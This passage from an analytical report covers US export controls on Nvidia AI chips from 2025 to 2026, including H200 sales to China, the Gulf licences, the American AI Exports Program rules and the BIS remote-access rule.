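On November 17 Kress reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. She was running the company because Huang had resigned the week before over reports about his personal conduct (he returned as chief executive later that month). Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, but BIS had tightened the rules on remote access to chips the day before.

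The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter, and the company had left such sales out of its forecast. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of total revenue, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so most of Nvidia's revenue from them came from other products.

The revenue and the reported stockpile are hard to reconcile. AsiaOne's figures imply that an H200 bought as part of a server cost very roughly $35,000 in late 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost more than $20 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the two sources overestimated the stockpile. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors, and it is consistent with deliveries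 of about 10,000 chips to each of several companies.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, received 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. His criticism is a little too strong, because the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

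Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix, and the committee said that every application rated the risk of diversion as low. New York Times reporters found both firms' offices empty. Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. But the length of the review does not show that it was careful, and a uniform "low" rating for 3.4 million chips is hard to defend.

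### The Gulf approvals

Gulf governments wanted Nvidia's newest chips. During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The Emirati technology company G42 planned to build a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Both companies were still waiting for export licenses when GTC opened in October.

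The Commerce Department licensed chip sales to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are among the most powerful Blackwell products. In the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, officials called the approvals consistent with the AI Action Plan and made them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with the two companies when the approvals were announced.

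Humain's 35,000 chips would cover its first purchase but little of the several hundred thousand it planned to buy afterward. Approving the chips in batches gave BIS some leverage, because it could withhold the next batch from a company that broke the security rules. Batch approval also meant that Nvidia could not count the sums announced in May as sales.

A year later the administration went further with Qatar. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership"; "Super Intelligence" was the name the administration had adopted that autumn for all AI. The department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 for data centers in Qatar run by American companies.

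That split addresses one of the main worries about the Gulf, that a local company might pass chips, or access to them, to China. American operators would have two thirds of the chips and so control who used most of the computing power. The agreement also sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, which BIS is supposed to monitor. The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars but did not name Nvidia, so AMD could win some of the business. As with the earlier deals, Qatar may buy up to 300,000 chips, but no one has to ship that many.

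### The argument over selling to China

Few people in Washington objected to the principle of selling chips to allies. China was much more contentious. Huang made his case many times between July 2025 and December 2026, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers write software for the chips they can get, and a great many of them are in China.
2. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep building on its software, and their models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them.
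3. If they cannot, they will buy from Huawei, which will then have a protected home market to pay for better chips.
4. Huawei will eventually sell those chips abroad, and America will lose influence in other countries as well.

EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang was still making the third point in December 2026. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But he did not ask for unlimited sales, and in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) he told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That position is compatible with selling China the H200 while withholding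 Blackwell.

Huang's opponents argue that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but cannot make enough advanced chips, partly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Compute is therefore the main constraint on Chinese AI companies, they say, and every H200 that Nvidia sells them relieves the shortage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei, like Huang, has a commercial interest in the matter.

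Prices in 2026 support the claim about a shortage, since companies wouldn't pay so much for an old chip if a local one met their needs. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

Estimates of Chinese output support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculated that the January rule allowed China up to 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, twice what the country could produce in 2026. Introl sells data center services, and its estimate is rough. But if it is approximately right, the 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have nearly tripled China's new supply for the year. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That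 is a fair description of what they meant for Nvidia's investors, but it is little guide to what the approved chips would have meant for China.

It is harder to know how much the controls have helped the United States. Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in April 2026 that they had strengthened America's advantage. Their claim, in the committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), relies on a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot check it. They also complained of smuggling and remote access, apparently with reason. Sellers on China's unofficial market were offering servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell there, for more than 20 million yuan.

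Huang's third step fared worst in 2026. He had warned that an American ban would hand Huawei a protected market, but Beijing protected the market even after Washington lifted the ban. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favor Chinese processors for inference, the everyday running of those models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. On those terms, China gets American chips for the work its own chips do worst, and Huawei keeps the rest of the demand. H200 sales therefore relieve the shortage without creating much of the dependence that Huang promised.

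The evidence better supports what he said about developers. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Some of China's largest technology companies evidently still wanted to build on Nvidia's platform, even though they could get only weaker hardware and their government was urging them to buy Chinese. If Nvidia delivers the cards, it will take in far more money from them than it has from the H200, and China could gain a great deal of computing power from chips that people arguing over the H200 have largely overlooked.

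## The export program and the new chip controls, October 2025 to December 2026

The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, was responsible for building Trump's export program. BIS, in the same department, continued to decide which chips needed a license. On November 16, 2026, the program produced its first 33 AI packages for the government to promote abroad, and BIS released a rule that made many chip exports harder.

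### How the program took shape

The department launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21, 2025, the last day the executive order allowed, based on the 90-day deadline given in Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The program did not yet have rules. A week later, during Nvidia's conference in the same city, the International Trade Administration (ITA) asked industry 28 questions in *American AI Exports Program* (2025), including whether each consortium needed a lead company, when foreign firms should be able to join, and whether to select many consortia or few. Companies wanted more time to answer, and ITA extended the deadline in November.

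The rules came with a call for proposals, which ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). ITA had said it intended to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days, so a consortium that submitted a complete proposal on the last day could have expected an answer by late September. The first designations came about eight weeks after that. By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

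### What the rules require

In April 2026, the International Trade Administration called for proposals from "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a complete package without needing a particular buyer. American officials can then show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of packages. Each package must cover all five layers in the executive order, from hardware to applications, and the largest supplier in each layer must belong to the consortium (*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026).

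Every consortium has one "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor member must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign company can join a consortium but cannot lead one.

The rules on American content and foreign participation vary by layer:

- **Hardware:** ITA presumes that a package meets its content test if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is American.
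- **AI models:** Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. A consortium can use a foreign open model if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it.
- **Data, security and applications:** Foreign companies can supply these layers.

Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot join a consortium as members, subcontractors or local partners. The ban also covers their open models, so a consortium cannot build its package on Qwen or DeepSeek.

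In exceptional cases, ITA also lets a foreign company, which it calls a "National Champion Enterprise", be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models, but only in a package for the company's own country. Under this exception, a French developer's model could be part of a package for France but not one for Brazil. This should help in countries that want American chips without giving up on their own AI companies.

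Nvidia could have trouble meeting the hardware test. ITA counts American parts, assembly and services associated with manufacturing, but TSMC still packages Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan. GPUs make up much of the value of an AI server, so an export package built around them might fall short of 51 percent unless some of Nvidia's American design work counts. AMD also relies on TSMC and has a similar problem. However, ITA treats the figure as a presumption, so it does not automatically reject a package that falls short and can ask the consortium for changes.

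The Commerce Secretary decides whether each package is in the national interest, after consulting other departments. He considers whether it follows the program's rules, advances the aims of the executive order, avoids security risks and has adequate cybersecurity. A consortium has a stronger case if its target country is choosing between American and Chinese technology and Washington can influence the choice. ITA does not score or rank proposals, and any number can succeed.

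A designated package gets one or more of four benefits, when officials think it is in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign governments and support in pursuing particular deals
- a place at government events
- priority review of related export license applications
- priority referrals to federal agencies that provide financing

ITA does not guarantee a license, a loan or a buyer for the package. It also kept the right to support American companies outside the program, so a company that stays out keeps access to the government's ordinary help for exporters.

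### Nvidia's package and AMD's eleven

Nvidia leads one designated package, which includes more than 50 companies, and belongs to 10 packages led by others. AMD leads 11 packages.

One large package makes sense for Nvidia. So many developers already use CUDA that the company can offer a foreign buyer a long list of partners to choose from. AMD has to show that a complete system works without Nvidia, which may be easier with smaller teams. The rules let a company join as many consortia as it likes, so entering several packages takes little beyond the paperwork.

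AMD leads a third of the packages on the list, although Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. AMD's share is weak evidence of what foreign buyers want, because consortia did not have to show that they had customers and ITA was willing to designate any package it judged to be in the national interest.

Companies that do not make chips can also lead packages. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one that runs on its own cloud system and combines its AI models with other companies' models. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that Salesforce's technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Like Nvidia, Salesforce had foreign customers long before the government added it to the program's list.

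### What designation adds

Nvidia hardly needs introductions to large foreign buyers, who already know the company, and its revenue was growing quickly before the government had designated any packages. The smaller companies in its consortium probably gain more, because a little-known cybersecurity firm might never get a meeting with a foreign ministry on its own.

Priority license review helps Nvidia more than promotion does. Humain and G42 waited about six months for their licenses, and Nvidia sells so much that a delay that long can postpone billions of dollars in revenue. But a faster review is only useful if BIS approves the license. Financing could also bring in buyers who cannot otherwise afford a data center.

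No publicly announced sale appears to have come from the program by early December 2026. The likeliest candidate was the Qatar agreement, which came a week after the designations, but the Commerce Department linked it to Trump's May 2025 deal with Qatar and did not mention the export program. The Saudi and Emirati licenses were even less likely to have depended on the program, because BIS granted them more than four months before the call for proposals opened. In early December the program's first packages were less than three weeks old, so the lack of sales is not yet evidence of failure, but it does mean that Nvidia's foreign revenue should not be credited to the program.

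The second phase, which opened on November 30, may be more useful to Nvidia. It is for "on-demand" consortia, which the U.S. Department of Commerce describes as teams formed in response to a particular export opportunity. These consortia have to offer only the layers that the deal requires. A foreign cloud company that already has its own software and wants GPUs and networking equipment does not have to consider a package that includes medical applications. Because every application will concern a specific deal, it should also be easier to tell whether the government's help led to a sale.

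### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could often legally rent them abroad, a gap the AI Action Plan had left open. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

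BIS mostly kept its old opinion and put the new restriction on the chips. A seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center anywhere outside the United States that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. Like the existing controls, the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

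The threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million in total processing performance. Roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 each, would reach it, as would about 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s. A leading AI company trains its models on tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

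The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep renting chips abroad for its feed. The agency's reasoning is reasonable, but the same GPUs can also train a language model, so BIS will have to rely on data centers to know what their customers are doing.

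The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries, as long as the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatened import restrictions and other consequences for any country that tolerates evasion.

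All five countries had been in the capped tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS removed in the same document. The new requirement is much narrower and sets no national caps. But the administration had criticized its predecessor for insulting friendly countries, and it was now singling out some of those countries itself.

The exemption for American companies is also in tension with the export program. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Kratsios promised to share "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Governments that talk about sovereign AI usually want local companies to own at least some of the data centers. In these five countries, local owners need a license that American owners do not. The distinction has a security purpose, because BIS has more power over American owners, but it also gives American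 cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

The rule took effect on November 19, three days after its release, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so the deadline could be difficult to meet given how long BIS took with Nvidia's China applications.

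### An example from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 5,000 B200s from Nvidia's designated package for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. American diplomats could introduce it to Nvidia's partners and support the deal in talks with the Malaysian government. ITA could refer the buyer to a federal agency for a loan and seek priority for the export license application.

The sale would still need that license, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. BIS could refuse it despite the designation. If an American company owned the same data center, Nvidia could ship the chips without this license and report the sale.

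Now suppose the data center plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company. That is about three times the threshold, so the remote-access control would apply as well. It would apply even if the data center had an American owner, because the exemption covers only the five-country requirement. Renting the company 200 chips would fall below the threshold, provided the data center had no other Chinese customers and no linked sites to count.

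The data center might also have no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but gain some a year later. It would then need a license before going over the threshold, even though Nvidia had already completed the sale. This is probably the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because Nvidia can check where its chips are but cannot easily see who is using them.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's compliance program

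Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under suspicion of giving Chinese firms remote access to Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 24 the department had blacklisted the company, so American companies, including Nvidia, need a license to sell it technology. House Democrats were already seeking records of the case. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled the investigation.

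Such access was often legal before the new rule, although BIS has made claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

Huang resigned in November after reports that included one of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, and its board, citing government input, said his return posed no national security risk (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, November 2026).

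The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the remote-access rule as a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. But the newspaper also called the rule "long-awaited", and a rule this detailed takes more than a few days to write, though the affair may have hastened its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it. This is surprising because BIS normally writes export controls itself.

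On November 30 Nvidia announced a larger compliance program. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) notes that Huang was due to testify to Congress that week. The main change concerns "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Those outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and by the announcement it covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

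In August 2025 Nvidia had insisted that monitoring software should depend on the customer's consent. It was now making location checks compulsory for one group of customers, though it had not accepted a remote kill switch. The change should make it harder for a neocloud to resell chips quietly. It would do much less about remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Singapore is still at the location its owner declared.

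Nvidia also promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It created a team to work with the intelligence agencies and the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both Huang and the board. These steps could help, but Nvidia did not explain in the announcement how it would check a data center's Chinese customers.

Huang testified to the Senate on December 3. He apologized for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His statements about smuggling and compliance could both be true, because a reseller can divert chips after Nvidia has sold them legally. A Justice Department official said the department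 had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026), but lawmakers signaled that they would keep investigating. Congress still has to establish how hard Nvidia looked for the smuggling that Huang now acknowledges.
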